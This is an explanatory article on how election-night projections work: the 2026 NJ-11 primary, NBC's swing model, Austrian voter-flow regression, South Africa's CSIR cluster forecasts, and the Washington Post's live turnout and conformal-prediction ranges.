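Before the polls closed in 2026, news organisations warned viewers to expect slow calls and changing leads. CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) said slow calls were normal and not a sign of fraud. Pantazi expected the first national returns to look too Republican again, and noted that the AP had taken seven or eight days to call control of the House in each of the previous three elections.

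Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). With a win that large, the states that were slow to count affected the size of the majority more than which party held it. California settled the last of its House seats about two weeks after the election. The result was 48 Democrats and four Republicans, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *5 Key Races That Changed the Face of California’s Congressional Delegation* (2026).

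Alaska reports election-day ballots and some early and absentee ballots on election night, and counts the rest over the following days. Much of the rural post goes through Anchorage, where bad weather can delay it. In the Senate race, the count shifted in the direction it usually does in Alaska, and Mary Peltola's lead nearly doubled between 13 and 14 November.

### The New Jersey primary of February 2026

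On 5 February 2026, Democrats in New Jersey's 11th congressional district chose a candidate for a special election. The former congressman Tom Malinowski took a large lead in the postal and early in-person votes. Decision Desk HQ, a company that compiles results and makes calls, and the New Jersey Globe, a political news site, both called the race for him. By 10:32 p.m., election-day votes had put the activist Analilia Mejia 486 votes ahead, and the Globe retracted its call in Fox (2026), *NJ-11 primary too close to call between Mejia, Malinowski*. Mejia won the nomination.

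Morris County, one of the three counties in the district, shows how far the first returns were from the final result. The Morris County Clerk's *Summary Results Report* (2026) gives 9,195 votes for Malinowski and 7,501 for Mejia, a lead of 1,694. It lists 10,413 of the 28,962 Democratic ballots as postal, 4,039 as early in-person and 13,967 as election-day, but it does not break down the candidates' votes by voting method.

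Decision Desk HQ's retraction supplies part of what is missing. Mediaite's *Decision Desk HQ RETRACTS New Jersey Democratic Primary Call as Race Tightens* quotes its explanation that Mejia had begun winning batches in Morris by 20 to 30 points, 65 points away from the result among absentee voters. Malinowski must therefore have led the postal vote by 35 to 45 points. Let a be that lead, e Mejia's lead on election day and v Malinowski's lead among early in-person voters, all as fractions. If the few provisional and other ballots split evenly, the official totals require

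10,413a + 4,039v − 13,967e = 1,694, with a + e = 0.65.

Malinowski also led among early in-person voters, but probably by no more than in the postal vote, so v should lie between zero and a. This assumption narrows Mejia's election-day lead to between 21 and 27 points and Malinowski's postal lead to between 38 and 44. The following reconstruction uses 25 and 40 as a middle case.

| Vote mode | Democratic ballots | Malinowski's lead | Lead in votes |
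|---|---|---|---|
| By post | 10,413 | 40 points | 4,165 |
| Early in person | 4,039 | 25 points | 1,021 |
| Election day | 13,967 | −25 points | −3,492 |
| Provisional and other | 543 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| All | 28,962 | 5.8 points | 1,694 |

After the postal and early votes, Malinowski led by about 5,190 votes out of 14,452, or 36 points. At that rate, Malinowski would have won the county by about 10,400 of its 28,962 votes. The actual lead was 1,694, so the extrapolation was too high by about 8,700 votes, or 30 points. For plausible values of e, the error is between 26 and 32 points. A random sample of 14,452 ballots would have given a margin within about 0.9 points of the county's result 95% of the time.

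These figures are approximate because Decision Desk HQ was describing only the batches it had seen, and the 65-point gap may not hold for every postal and election-day ballot in the county. But the official totals limit how wrong the reconstruction can be. Even if Mejia's election-day lead was only 20 points and early in-person voters split evenly, Malinowski would have needed a 31-point lead in the first half of the count to finish 1,694 votes ahead.

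Malinowski still won Morris County, but not by enough to win the district. The day after the primary, Mejia led by 676 votes across the three counties, as Fox (2026) reported in *Mejia now leads Malinowski by 676 votes, with race still uncalled*. Each point of Mejia's election-day lead in Morris equaled about 140 votes, so a lead there of 20 points instead of 25 would have erased the 676-vote margin.

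The number of remaining votes was also uncertain. Fox (2026), in *Mejia retains narrow lead in NJ-11 nailbiter*, noted that the district's regular Democratic primary in 2024 drew 51,848 votes. The New Jersey Division of Elections' *Official Special Primary Election Turnout* (2026) lists 67,770 Democratic ballots, so a forecaster who expected the 2024 turnout would have been almost 16,000 votes too low. Late that night, with about 61,600 votes counted, the Globe correctly put the count at 91% complete, while Mediaite put it at roughly 95%. Mediaite's figure implied that some 3,200 votes remained, but the true number was about 6,200.

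Malinowski's campaign hoped that the remaining postal ballots would favour him as strongly as the earlier ones. That would have been a reasonable forecast based on voting method alone, but Fox observed that late-counted ballots of every kind seemed less favourable to him than those counted earlier. Mejia's lead grew from 488 to 676 on the first afternoon of further counting. Malinowski conceded on 10 February, when postal ballots could still arrive for another day and the AP had not yet called the race, according to Catalini (2026), in *Malinowski concedes to Mejia in Democratic special election primary in New Jersey*.

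### What a forecaster can know beforehand

The rules are public before the election, so a decision desk can find out whether a state allows preprocessing, when postal ballots must arrive and which vote mode officials will report first. It can also look up how quickly each state counted last time. Rakich (2026), in *When to expect the results of the 2026 election*, written for the news site Votebeat, used half-hourly figures from 2024 and found them a fairly good guide because states that count quickly or slowly usually do so again.

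Rules alone are a poor predictor of how quickly votes are reported early on. Curiel and colleagues used the three factors in the table to estimate the share of the vote that a state would have reported by a given time. Their estimates were typically off by 19 percentage points after four hours and by five points after 48 hours. Local equipment, staffing and habits account for some of the remaining error. Some delays follow no pattern, like the one caused by an error in Milwaukee in the August 2026 primary.

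A few surprises are mistakes in the data. On 7 November 2020, the results feed the researchers were following added 76,929 nonexistent votes in West Virginia, which took the state to 108% of its eventual total. The correction came more than a day later. A desk that compares each batch with the number of votes it expects can catch an error this large, but a smaller one may look like an ordinary batch.

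How much the results will differ between voting methods is harder to know in advance. In a general election, past results and the party registration of people who have returned ballots give some idea of the gap. They help much less in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. New Jersey's primary also had 13 candidates, was part of a special election held in February, and drew far higher turnout than expected.

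A gap as large as the one in Morris County shows up quickly once election-day votes start to arrive. In a batch of 500 ballots, the margin has a standard error of about three points from chance, while the gap between voting modes was 65 points. The batches need to come from several towns because results varied by town. Malinowski won 58% in Harding, while Mejia won Dover by 45% to 18%. The Globe made its call from postal and early in-person votes, before it had this evidence.

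## Projecting the uncounted places from past results

When early returns come from unrepresentative places, a forecaster can compare each place with its own past results. If a Democrat wins 22% in a rural county where the last Democrat won 20%, the two-point gain may well recur elsewhere, even though 22% is a poor estimate of the statewide share. The standard method is to measure this swing in the places that have reported and add it to the past results of the places that have not.

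### A state with 15 counties

Trussler (2023), in *How the Decision Desk Works*, explains the method for NBC's decision desk using an invented state with 15 counties and two candidates, whose votes arrive in 18 updates. Trussler generated the votes, so it is known from the start that the Democrat wins 58.2% of the vote.

The first update contains 7,773 votes from five counties, and the Democrat has 27.8% of them. Almost half of the votes come from county 4, the most Republican county in the state. The Democrat's raw share takes most of the night to recover, and reaches 57.1% at the twelfth update.

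The first improvement is to weight each county by its expected vote instead of by the votes it has reported so far. Each reporting county keeps its own share, and the ten counties that have not reported get the statewide 27.8%. Weighting keeps county 4 from counting as half the state just because it reported early. The statewide estimate then comes close to the truth after about the eighth update, but the estimates for the unreported counties are still far off at first. Democrats won 87% in county 12 last time, so 27.8% is a poor guess there.

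The second improvement is to use the swing. These are the five counties in the first update:

| County | Votes so far | Democratic share last time | Democratic share now | Swing in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 43.0% | 43.5% | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3,564 | 5.4% | 5.4% | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1,961 | 19.8% | 20.4% | +0.6 |
| 11 | 1,149 | 71.5% | 83.0% | +11.6 |
| 13 | 736 | 62.2% | 61.8% | −0.4 |

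The average swing is 2.4 points towards the Democrat. Adding it to county 12's past result gives 89.4%, which is much closer to the 95.8% the county shows by the twelfth update. Trussler's printed code subtracts the new share from the old one, so it moves the counties that haven't reported yet 2.4 points the wrong way. That probably helps explain why the projection in the example starts a little low, though it is close to the right answer all night.

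The projected share for the state is

P = Σ Vᵢpᵢ / Σ Vᵢ,

where the sums run over all counties and Vᵢ is the expected vote in county i. If the county has reported votes, pᵢ is its share so far. If it has not, pᵢ = bᵢ + s, where bᵢ is its baseline and s is the average swing.

Swings between elections can be fairly even. Trussler compares Joe Biden's share in each Pennsylvania county in 2020 with Josh Shapiro's in the 2022 election for governor. Shapiro did better by an average of 7.2 points, and the gain was similar across most of the state. A desk still has to choose which earlier election to use. Fienberg writes that NBC in the 1960s relied on political scientists to judge which past election most resembled the new one.

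### Estimating turnout during the count

The method must also forecast how many votes each county will cast. Trussler starts by guessing that every county will cast 95% as many votes as last time. By the twelfth update, four counties have finished counting, with totals of 69.8%, 68.1%, 87.8% and 90.6% of their past vote. These average 79.1%, so the method now applies that figure to the unfinished counties and uses the actual totals for the finished ones.

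The original 95% had no effect on the projected share, because it multiplied every county's past vote by the same number, which cancels out of the formula. But it did affect the estimate of the remaining votes. If the unfinished counties cast 200,000 votes last time, the first guess implies a total of 190,000 there, and the new one implies 158,000. That leaves 32,000 fewer votes to count, so the trailing candidate has less room to catch up.

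Once some counties have finished, the ratio affects the share too, because it determines how much weight the unfinished counties get relative to the finished ones. A single ratio can still be wrong for every kind of county. The two finished counties with ratios below 70% lean Republican, and the two with ratios near 90% are strongly Democratic. For example, if two unfinished counties each cast 100,000 votes last time, the Democrat might be heading for 75% in one and 35% in the other. If turnout is 79% of the past vote in both, the Democrat gets 55% of their combined vote. If it is 89% in the Democratic county and 69% in the Republican one, the Democrat gets 57.5%.

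### When places do not swing together

The method assumes that the swing is the same everywhere, but it varies even in Trussler's invented state. By the twelfth update, all 15 counties have votes, and their swings range from −0.4 to +11.6 points. The six counties where Democrats won more than 70% last time swung by an average of 5.5 points, and the other nine by 1.1. The first update's estimate of 2.4 was close to the eventual average of 2.8 only because it happened to include county 11, as the other four counties in that update averaged less than 0.2.

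To address this, NBC splits a state into strata, by party strength or by region, and estimates swing and turnout separately in each. In 2020, for example, suburban counties shifted a lot and rural ones did not. But early in the count, each stratum has less data than the state as a whole. In the first update, county 11 is the only strongly Democratic county with votes reported. Adding its 11.6-point swing to the 88.5% that Democrats won last time in county 6 gives a projected share slightly above 100%.

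Applying the swing to the odds instead of the percentage keeps projected shares between 0% and 100%. In county 11, the odds of a vote being Democratic rose from 2.50 to 4.89, a factor of 1.95. Applying the same factor in county 6 gives a projected Democratic share of 93.7%, compared with its share of 94.8% at the twelfth update.

Another remedy is to pull a stratum's swing towards the statewide figure until more of its counties report. For example, giving county 11's swing a weight of one quarter and the statewide average three quarters would produce a projected swing of 4.7 points for the strongly Democratic counties. These weights are only illustrative, but the principle is old. Tukey's team at NBC combined precincts, counties and the state in this way, which Tukey called "borrowing strength", according to Fienberg.

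The second assumption is that the votes a county has reported are representative of those it has yet to report. The 15-county example hardly tests this, because in all five counties that report first, the Democratic share changes by less than a tenth of a point between the first and twelfth updates. Early votes in real counties can be less representative. Trussler gives the example of Philadelphia, where the far north-east is the most Republican part of the city. If its precincts report first, the whole city will seem to have swung to the Republicans. Analysts therefore have reason to check a very large swing, like county 11's, before applying it to other counties. They can look at county websites to see which precincts have reported, but sometimes they have to wait for more results.

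Differences between vote modes require another correction, treating each mode in each county as a separate place with its own baseline. Suppose Democrats won 68% of a county's postal votes and 38% of its election-day votes last time. This time the postal votes are counted first, and 70% are Democratic. A projection that treats the county as one place would give Democrats 70% overall. With separate baselines, the two-point swing in postal votes is added to the election-day baseline, giving 40% for election-day votes. If postal votes are 40% of the total, the projection for the county is 52%.

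This correction needs a forecast of how many people will vote by each mode. If postal votes make up only 30% of the total, the same calculation gives 49%, and the projected winner changes. Results by vote mode are also full of errors, according to Trussler, who says that NBC's models for them worked in perhaps three states. Even within one mode, late ballots can differ from early ones, as they did in Arizona in 2020.

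### Following voters from party to party

One swing figure is enough for two candidates, but with seven parties a forecaster needs to know which parties are gaining votes from which others. Austrian forecasters use ecological regression, which uses the totals at each polling station to estimate how groups of voters moved between parties. The method, described in *Evolving Accuracy* (Hochreiter and Waldhauser, 2012), treats people who did not vote as one more party, so it also estimates turnout.

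Let qⱼ be the share of a station's electorate that chose party j last time, and xᵢⱼ the fraction of those people who now choose party i. Then party i's new share of the electorate is

pᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼqⱼ.

The fractions form a matrix. In this invented example, party C is new:

| Choice last time | Now A | Now B | Now C | Not voting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
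| Did not vote | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose that at an uncounted station 50% of the electorate voted for A last time, 20% voted for B and 30% did not vote. Using the matrix, the forecast for A is 0.75 × 50 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 40% of the electorate. B gets 20%, C gets 12.5%, and 27.5% do not vote. As shares of the votes cast, A, B and C get 55.2%, 27.6% and 17.2%. Party C gets a forecast even though it has no past result.

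One station's results are not enough to estimate the matrix of voter flows. If A falls by five points and C rises by five, A's voters may have switched to C, or they may have stayed at home while former non-voters chose C. Regression distinguishes between these explanations by comparing stations where A used to be strong with stations where it was weak. Even if the estimated flows are wrong, the projected totals can still be good, provided the uncounted stations resemble the counted ones.

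An ordinary regression doesn't keep the fractions between 0 and 100%, and they can go well outside that range when stations follow different trends. Forecasters therefore group stations that they expect to follow similar trends and estimate a matrix for each group. A group needs enough stations for a stable estimate, including some that report early, but a very large group hides real differences. Senior researchers traditionally grouped the stations by hand, with the help of standard clustering software.

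### Choosing the groups by computer in Styria

Hochreiter and Waldhauser used a genetic algorithm to choose the groups. Their data came from the 2010 election in the Austrian province of Styria, with the 2008 national election as the baseline, and covered 542 constituencies and seven parties, plus non-voters. Styria is hard to project because much of it is rural valleys, while the largest share of the votes comes from the capital, Graz.

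The algorithm started with 100 random ways of dividing the constituencies into ten groups. It scored each one by the error of the forecast it produced, kept the best tenth, and combined good groupings to make new ones. It also made occasional random changes and added some entirely new groupings, to keep the search from converging too early on a mediocre answer. It repeated these steps for 500 generations.

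For the test forecast, the researchers treated 36.9% of the constituencies, with 90% of the electorate, as uncounted. The forecast therefore relied on about 342 mostly small constituencies with the other 10%. The table shows the largest error, in percentage points, for any party or, in the last column, for non-voters.

| How the groups were chosen | Share of valid votes | Share of the whole electorate |
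|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| By algorithm, to minimise errors in vote totals | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| By algorithm, to minimise errors in shares of valid votes | 0.1 | 17.4 |

Hochreiter and Waldhauser's algorithm chose its groups by comparing forecasts with the 2010 result, and they then measured its error against that same result. The error was 0.1 points with a tenth of the electorate counted, which would be remarkable in a real forecast. But there are 10⁵⁴² ways to assign 542 constituencies to ten labelled groups, so it is not surprising that one of them reproduces seven party shares almost exactly. To show that anyone could have found such a grouping before the election, the researchers would have had to choose groups using earlier elections and try them on a later one.

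The grouping that was best for party shares was also the worst for shares of the electorate, with an error of 17.4 points. It probably got turnout badly wrong, with little effect on the parties' relative strength. The hand-made groups were off by at most 0.8 points on valid votes. That is a more believable guide to how accurate the method can be, though it still comes from a single election.

### Grouping districts in South Africa

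The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a public research body, projects South Africa's election results for the national broadcaster, the SABC. It uses past elections only to decide which places to group together. The country elects its parliament by proportional representation, so the CSIR has to project every party's share, and there are no exit polls. Affluent urban districts have tended to report first, so early results overstate support for the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition to the African National Congress (ANC).

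Greben, Elphinstone and Holloway (2006), in *A model for election night forecasting*, describe the version that the CSIR used in 2004. They grouped the country's voting districts into 20 clusters by how each district had voted in 1999. The distance between two districts is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their party shares, so districts with similar results are close together.

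A district can belong partly to several clusters. Its membership in each is proportional to 1/d¹⁰, where d is the district's distance from the cluster's centre, and its memberships add up to one. If the second-nearest centre is 10% further away than the nearest and all the others are remote, the district belongs 72% to the nearest cluster and 28% to the second. If the second centre is twice as far away, the nearest cluster gets 99.9%. Greben and colleagues later found that a fifth power, which spreads membership more evenly, worked better than a tenth.

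On election night the calculation has four steps:

1. For each cluster, average the new party shares in all the districts that have reported, weighting each district by its votes and its membership of the cluster.
2. Estimate the cluster's turnout from the same districts.
3. For each uncounted district, combine the clusters' estimates according to its memberships.
4. Multiply by the number of registered voters and add the results to the votes already counted.

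Suppose a party has 40% in cluster A, where turnout is 80%, and 70% in cluster B, where turnout is 60%. An uncounted district has 1,000 registered voters and is one quarter A and three quarters B. Its expected turnout is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%, which is 650 votes. The party's expected votes are 80 from A and 315 from B, for a total of 395, or 60.8%.

This method needs more than one cluster, since a single cluster would just extend the raw result to the rest of the country. But if every district had its own cluster, counted districts would be no guide to uncounted ones. When Greben and colleagues applied the 1999 clusters to the 2004 results, 16 clusters worked best, but any number from 10 to 40 worked almost as well.

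In *2014 Election forecast*, Ittmann, Holloway and Dudeni-Tlhone (2017) measured how much of the vote officials had to count before the average error for the three largest parties fell below one point and stayed there.

| Election | CSIR projection | Raw count |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, national | 10% | 76% |
| 2006, municipal | 9% | 51% |
| 2009, national | 4% | 41% |
| 2011, municipal | 8% | 47% |
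| 2014, national | 42% | 42% |

In the first four elections, the CSIR's projection was accurate far sooner than the count. In 2009 people wanted to know whether the ANC would keep a two-thirds majority. With 5% of the votes counted, the CSIR projected that the ANC would fall short, with 65.6%. The ANC still had over 67% when about 90% of the votes had been counted, but its final result was 65.9%.

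In 2014 the raw count was closer than the projection to the ANC's final share. With about 40% of the votes counted, the ANC had 61.7% in the raw count and 63.3% in the projection, and it finished with 62.15%. The projection also underestimated a new party, the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), at 4.8%, when its final share was 6.35%.

Ittmann and colleagues found two causes. Officials had declared only 17.9% of the districts in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, compared with 49.3% nationally. The EFF was strong there and had disputed many results, which officials held back for checks and recounts. The clusters were also out of date, because districts that had voted alike in 2009 responded differently to the EFF.

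To separate the two causes, the researchers reran the 2014 count in its original order, but with clusters based on the final 2014 results. With 1% of the votes counted, the average error for the three largest parties fell below one point. As in Styria, no forecaster could have done this on election night, because it required the final results. But the counting order was the same in both runs, so the poor clusters must have caused much of the original error.

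### The South African projections of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 election was a harder test because a new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), led by former president Jacob Zuma, won more than a seventh of the vote. IOL's *Elections 2024* (2024) gives the CSIR's projection and the raw count on the afternoon after the vote, when about 20% of districts had been declared. The final figures come from EWN's *IN PICS* (2024) and, for the EFF, from SABC's *IEC pronounces elections free and fair, releases final results* (2024).

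| Party | Raw count | CSIR projection | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 43.0% | 41.8% | 40.2% |
| DA | 24.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| MK | 8.0% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| EFF | 8.9% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The average error was 0.8 points for the projection and 3.2 for the raw count. The districts declared by then held only about 14% of the votes, and MK won nearly 16% of the rest. MK was fourth in the raw count, behind the EFF, but the projection correctly put it third. The CSIR had also been right that the ANC would lose its majority. TechCentral reported that the CSIR made that projection with 8.24% of districts declared.

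The ANC's figure was the least accurate. The CSIR projected 42% at that first stage and 41.65% with 12.85% of districts in, according to htxt (2024). It still projected 41.7% that evening, with over 35% of the votes declared, as SABC's *CSIR confident of its elections prediction* (2024) reported. A CSIR scientist cited this steadiness as a sign of accuracy. Greben and colleagues had also trusted a projection once it stopped fluctuating and showed no steady rise or fall. The ANC's projection met that test all day in 2024 but was still about 1.5 points too high, so a projection can pass the test and still be biased.

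That error was within the CSIR's stated two-point margin, and it did not matter because the ANC was so far below 50%. In a close race, an error of that size can change the order of the parties. After the 2016 municipal elections, the CSIR described its projection for Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, as close to accurate, although it had put the leading parties in the wrong order.

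Projections for the municipal elections of November 2026 varied in accuracy. Mawson (2026), in *CSIR algorithm puts DA Joburg vote off by six points*, compared the CSIR's projections two days after the vote with the official count at about the same time. For the three leading parties, the projections were within half a point of the count in Ekurhuleni and within 1.5 points in Tshwane. But in Johannesburg the CSIR projected 34.5% for the DA, while the count showed 40.45%. In Cape Town the projected figure was 56.7% and the count showed 61.45%.

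A projection is supposed to differ from an unrepresentative partial count, so those gaps alone don't show an error. *Joburg after the vote* (Haffajee, 2026) reported that the DA finished below 40% in Johannesburg, so the raw count was a little too high and the projection was less than 5.5 points too low. The projection was closer than the raw count only if the DA's final share was under about 37.5%.

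### When the past is a poor guide

A new party has no past results to use as a baseline, so simple swing methods cannot project its vote properly. If the party's past share is zero everywhere, adding an average swing gives it the same share in every place that has not yet reported. According to Fienberg, serious independent candidates caused a similar problem for NBC's early models, and the team had to extend them.

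Matrices and clusters can handle a new party if its support follows old voting patterns. The 2009 result of the Congress of the People, a breakaway from the ANC, is weak evidence of this, although Ittmann and colleagues took it to show that the model could cope with new parties. With 5% of the votes counted, the CSIR projected 6.8% for the party, but the raw count of 7.25% was closer to its final 7.4%. MK's 2024 result is better evidence, because the projection had to add six points to the raw share and was nearly right, but the EFF's 2014 result is a counterexample.

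Ittmann and colleagues' distance measure makes new and small parties harder to project. Differences in the vote share of a party with 60% support usually dominate the sum of squares, so the clusters separate districts mainly by support for large parties. When the researchers gave the EFF's votes extra weight in forming the 2014 clusters, its projection was, from the start, within a percentage point of the result. That again relied on the final results, and nobody knows before an election which new party will need the extra weight.

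Redrawn boundaries cause a different problem because the old totals no longer match the new places. Suppose a county gave a party 60% last time, with 75% in its northern half and 45% in its southern half, and a new district takes in only the north. If a forecaster uses 60% as the baseline and the north votes exactly as before, the party seems to have gained 15 points. The method then adds that false swing to its projection for every uncounted place. Forecasters can avoid this by adding up the old results from precincts inside the new boundaries, but precincts change too. South Africa had 15,002 voting districts in 2000 and 16,966 in 2004, so at least 1,964 of the later ones had no exact predecessor.

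Even where the boundaries stay the same, the electorate changes as some voters die and others come of age. Hochreiter and Waldhauser apply the old party shares to the new number of voters, which assumes that the newcomers vote like everyone else, and rely on the regression to account for any difference.

Primaries like the one in New Jersey's 11th district often have no usable baseline, because most of the candidates may never have run against each other. An earlier primary between similar candidates can help, but the forecaster has to decide which new candidate corresponds to which old one.

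Forecasters without a past election to use can still group places by demographics. The CSIR did this in 1999, building its clusters from the 1996 census because it had no suitable earlier result. Greben and colleagues report that those projections worked but approached the final result more slowly than later ones based on past votes. The forecasters also had to decide how much income, language or age would matter to voters before they had any votes to check those choices against.

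## Measuring how far off a projection may be

A forecaster needs to know the likely size of a projection's error. A projected lead of two points is safe if projections at that stage are usually within half a point, but not if they are often off by three. The textbook 95% confidence interval is badly wrong on election night. In the first update from Trussler's invented state, the Democrat had 27.8% of 7,773 votes. The textbook standard error is 0.51 points, which gives an interval from 26.8% to 28.8%. The Democrat finished with 58.2%, about 60 standard errors above the early figure.

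The formula works better with swings than with raw votes, but it can still fail. The five swings in that update give a 95% interval from −3.9 to +8.8 points, which contains the later average for all 15 counties. Without county 11, which had the large swing, the interval would have run from −0.6 to +0.9 and excluded that average. The formula assumes that the counties reporting first are a random sample. When the early counties happen to have similar swings, the interval is narrow even if the rest of the state is swinging differently.

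### Rerunning the model on other nights

NBC's decision desk measures its error by running its model on data from old elections and recording how far the estimate was from the final result at each point in the night. To illustrate this, Trussler simulated the invented election night 500 times and ran the model on each simulation. The standard deviation of the error fell from 1.65 points at the first update to 0.34 at the seventeenth, and was practically zero at the eighteenth and last.

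Trussler suggests using these figures in place of standard errors. The table's last column does this for a candidate whose projected share is 51%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Update | Standard deviation of the error | Win probability at a projected 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 points | 73% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 16 | 0.45 | 99% |
| 17 | 0.34 | 99.8% |

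Trussler describes these as errors in the margin, but the printed code estimates the Democrat's share, so the table lists them as errors in the share. Errors in the margin would be twice as large. Either way, the error takes eleven updates to halve and then falls quickly at the end.

A standard deviation measures how much the errors vary from night to night, but not any bias that all the nights share. If the model is also one point too low on average, its typical error at the first update is √(1.65² + 1²), or 1.93 points. Simulated nights are also limited because they vary only in the ways the programmer thought of. Past elections include real surprises, but the number of past elections is small, and some took place under different voting rules.

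The Washington Post's open-source election-night software, *elex-live-model*, can run a more specific test. Suppose 40 counties have reported. The software takes the same counties' results from an earlier election, uses them to project that election's outcome, and compares the projection with the known result. If the projection is three points too Democratic, tonight's 40 counties are probably unrepresentative in a way that the model does not correct. The test cannot detect a difference between counties that is new this year.

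### The Washington Post's first live model

The Post designed its first live model for the 2020 general election and tested it on Virginia's legislative elections in November 2019. *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2019) describes how the model forecast turnout in each precinct. Before election night, an ordinary regression predicted each precinct's turnout from earlier general elections, recent primaries, and the age and ethnicity of its residents. As precincts reported, the model used the difference between their actual and predicted turnout to revise the forecasts for the others.

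The size of each revision depends on how closely two precincts' turnout tends to vary together. Suppose the model expects 1,000 votes in each of two precincts, with a standard deviation of 200 and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. If the first reports 1,200 votes, the forecast for the second rises by 0.6 × 200, to 1,120, and its standard deviation falls to 160. For many precincts at once, the formula is

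new forecast = μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(a − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the original forecasts for the unreported and reported precincts, and a is the turnout in the reported ones. Σ₂₂ contains the variances and covariances of the reported precincts, and Σ₁₂ the covariances between the two groups.

These covariances were the hardest part. Virginia has about 2,000 precincts, so the full table has some two million different entries, and the Post had at most four comparable elections to estimate them from. A direct estimate was so unstable that the model's uncertainty dropped to almost nothing after a few precincts had reported. For the state Senate, the team reduced the table to three numbers: one variance, one covariance for precincts in the same district and one for precincts in different districts. For the House of Delegates, they made the covariance depend on how far apart two precincts were and how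 much their populations differed.

The forecast for total turnout in the House races started 10.3% too low. It was 3.2% too low with a quarter of precincts reporting and 0.7% too low with three quarters reporting. In the Senate races, the forecast was 1.2% too low at the halfway point but 4.3% too high when 92% of precincts had reported. A forecast can get worse as the count goes on if the latest precincts to report are a poor guide to the rest.

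Bronner and colleagues also published the coverage of their ranges, meaning the share of actual results that fell inside them. The target was 95%.

| Precincts reporting | House of Delegates | State Senate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% |
| 25% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 86% |
| 75% | 86% | 81% |
| Last update (87% and 92%) | 95% | 91% |

At its worst, the Senate model produced ranges that missed 19% of results, when they should have missed 5%. Bronner and colleagues suspected that the counting order was to blame, because rural precincts reported first and turnout was probably especially high in the Democratic cities that reported late. The ranges also narrowed too fast. Halfway through the House count, they were about a third of their original width, when the team had expected about half.

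Few other figures of this kind exist because, as Bronner and colleagues point out, news organisations rarely release performance data for their live models. The 81% also comes from only one night. A single turnout surprise in the cities could have caused many of the misses, so the figure is a less precise estimate of the model's reliability than you would expect from the number of precincts.

### Ranges from conformal prediction

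For the 2020 presidential election, Bronner and John Cherian, a doctoral student at Stanford, built a different model. It compared each county that had finished counting with its own 2016 result and assumed that demographically similar counties would change in the same way. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* reports that they tested the model on every presidential election since 1992 and that its predictions closely matched the results.

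This model uses quantile regression to produce a range directly. Ordinary regression estimates an average, while quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile, such as the value that 95% of similar counties will stay below. To estimate the 95th percentile, the computer penalises a result above the estimate 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. A second regression for the 5th percentile gives the lower end of a 90% range.

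A range fitted this way tends to be too narrow for new counties because the regression has adapted itself to the counties it was fitted to. Conformal prediction corrects the width by checking the model's errors on counties that it has not seen. It works for almost any model and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, set out before extending it, the forecaster does the following:

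1. Fit the model on some of the finished counties and set n others aside.
2. Predict each of those n counties and list the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% range, take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and go that far above and below the prediction for an uncounted county.

With 99 counties set aside, step 3 uses the 90th smallest error. If the uncounted county is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. A finite 90% range requires setting aside at least nine counties. With eight, step 3 would use the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight errors, so the range is infinite.

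The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. A random draw of counties meets this condition. The counties can differ greatly, as long as the order in which they report is unrelated to how they voted.

The Post combined this with quantile regression. Suppose the regression predicts that the number of Democratic votes in a county will change by between −5% and +20%. The forecaster checks how far the results in the other counties fell outside their predicted ranges, and finds that adding three points at each end would have captured 90% of the results. If the county cast 50,000 Democratic votes last time, its range widens from 47,500–60,000 to 46,000–61,500. The correction can also be negative, which narrows ranges that are too wide.

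The two percentiles come from separate regressions, so the range can be asymmetrical. On election night in 2020, Joe Biden's ranges extended further above the estimate than below it. Results from suburban counties that had finished counting showed that Biden could do much better than the Democrats had in 2016, but was very unlikely to do worse.

### When the counting order breaks the guarantee

Eastern and rural counties tend to report first on election night, so counties are not exchangeable. To measure how much this affects predictions, Barber and colleagues used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote from 2016 to 2020 in the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal prediction ranges, which were meant to contain 90% of the results, contained 74.3% with least squares and 78.2% with quantile regression.

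They then gave more weight to finished counties whose 2016 population resembled that of the county they were predicting. Coverage rose to between 82% and 84%, so weighting removed about half of the shortfall or a little more. Barber and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss of coverage. If finished county i has weight wᵢ, the loss is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the probabilities for the whole data set would change if that county and the uncounted one traded places. It is zero if the swap makes no difference and one if the swap would always be detectable. This explains why weighting similar counties helps, but a forecaster cannot calculate the limit on the night because dᵢ depends partly on votes that nobody has counted.

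Another approach is to adjust the ranges whenever they start to miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replicated the core of the Post's 2020 method on about 3,000 counties, taking them in order of time zone and at random within each zone. They started with an allowed miss rate of 10%. After each miss they lowered it by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and after each hit they raised it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

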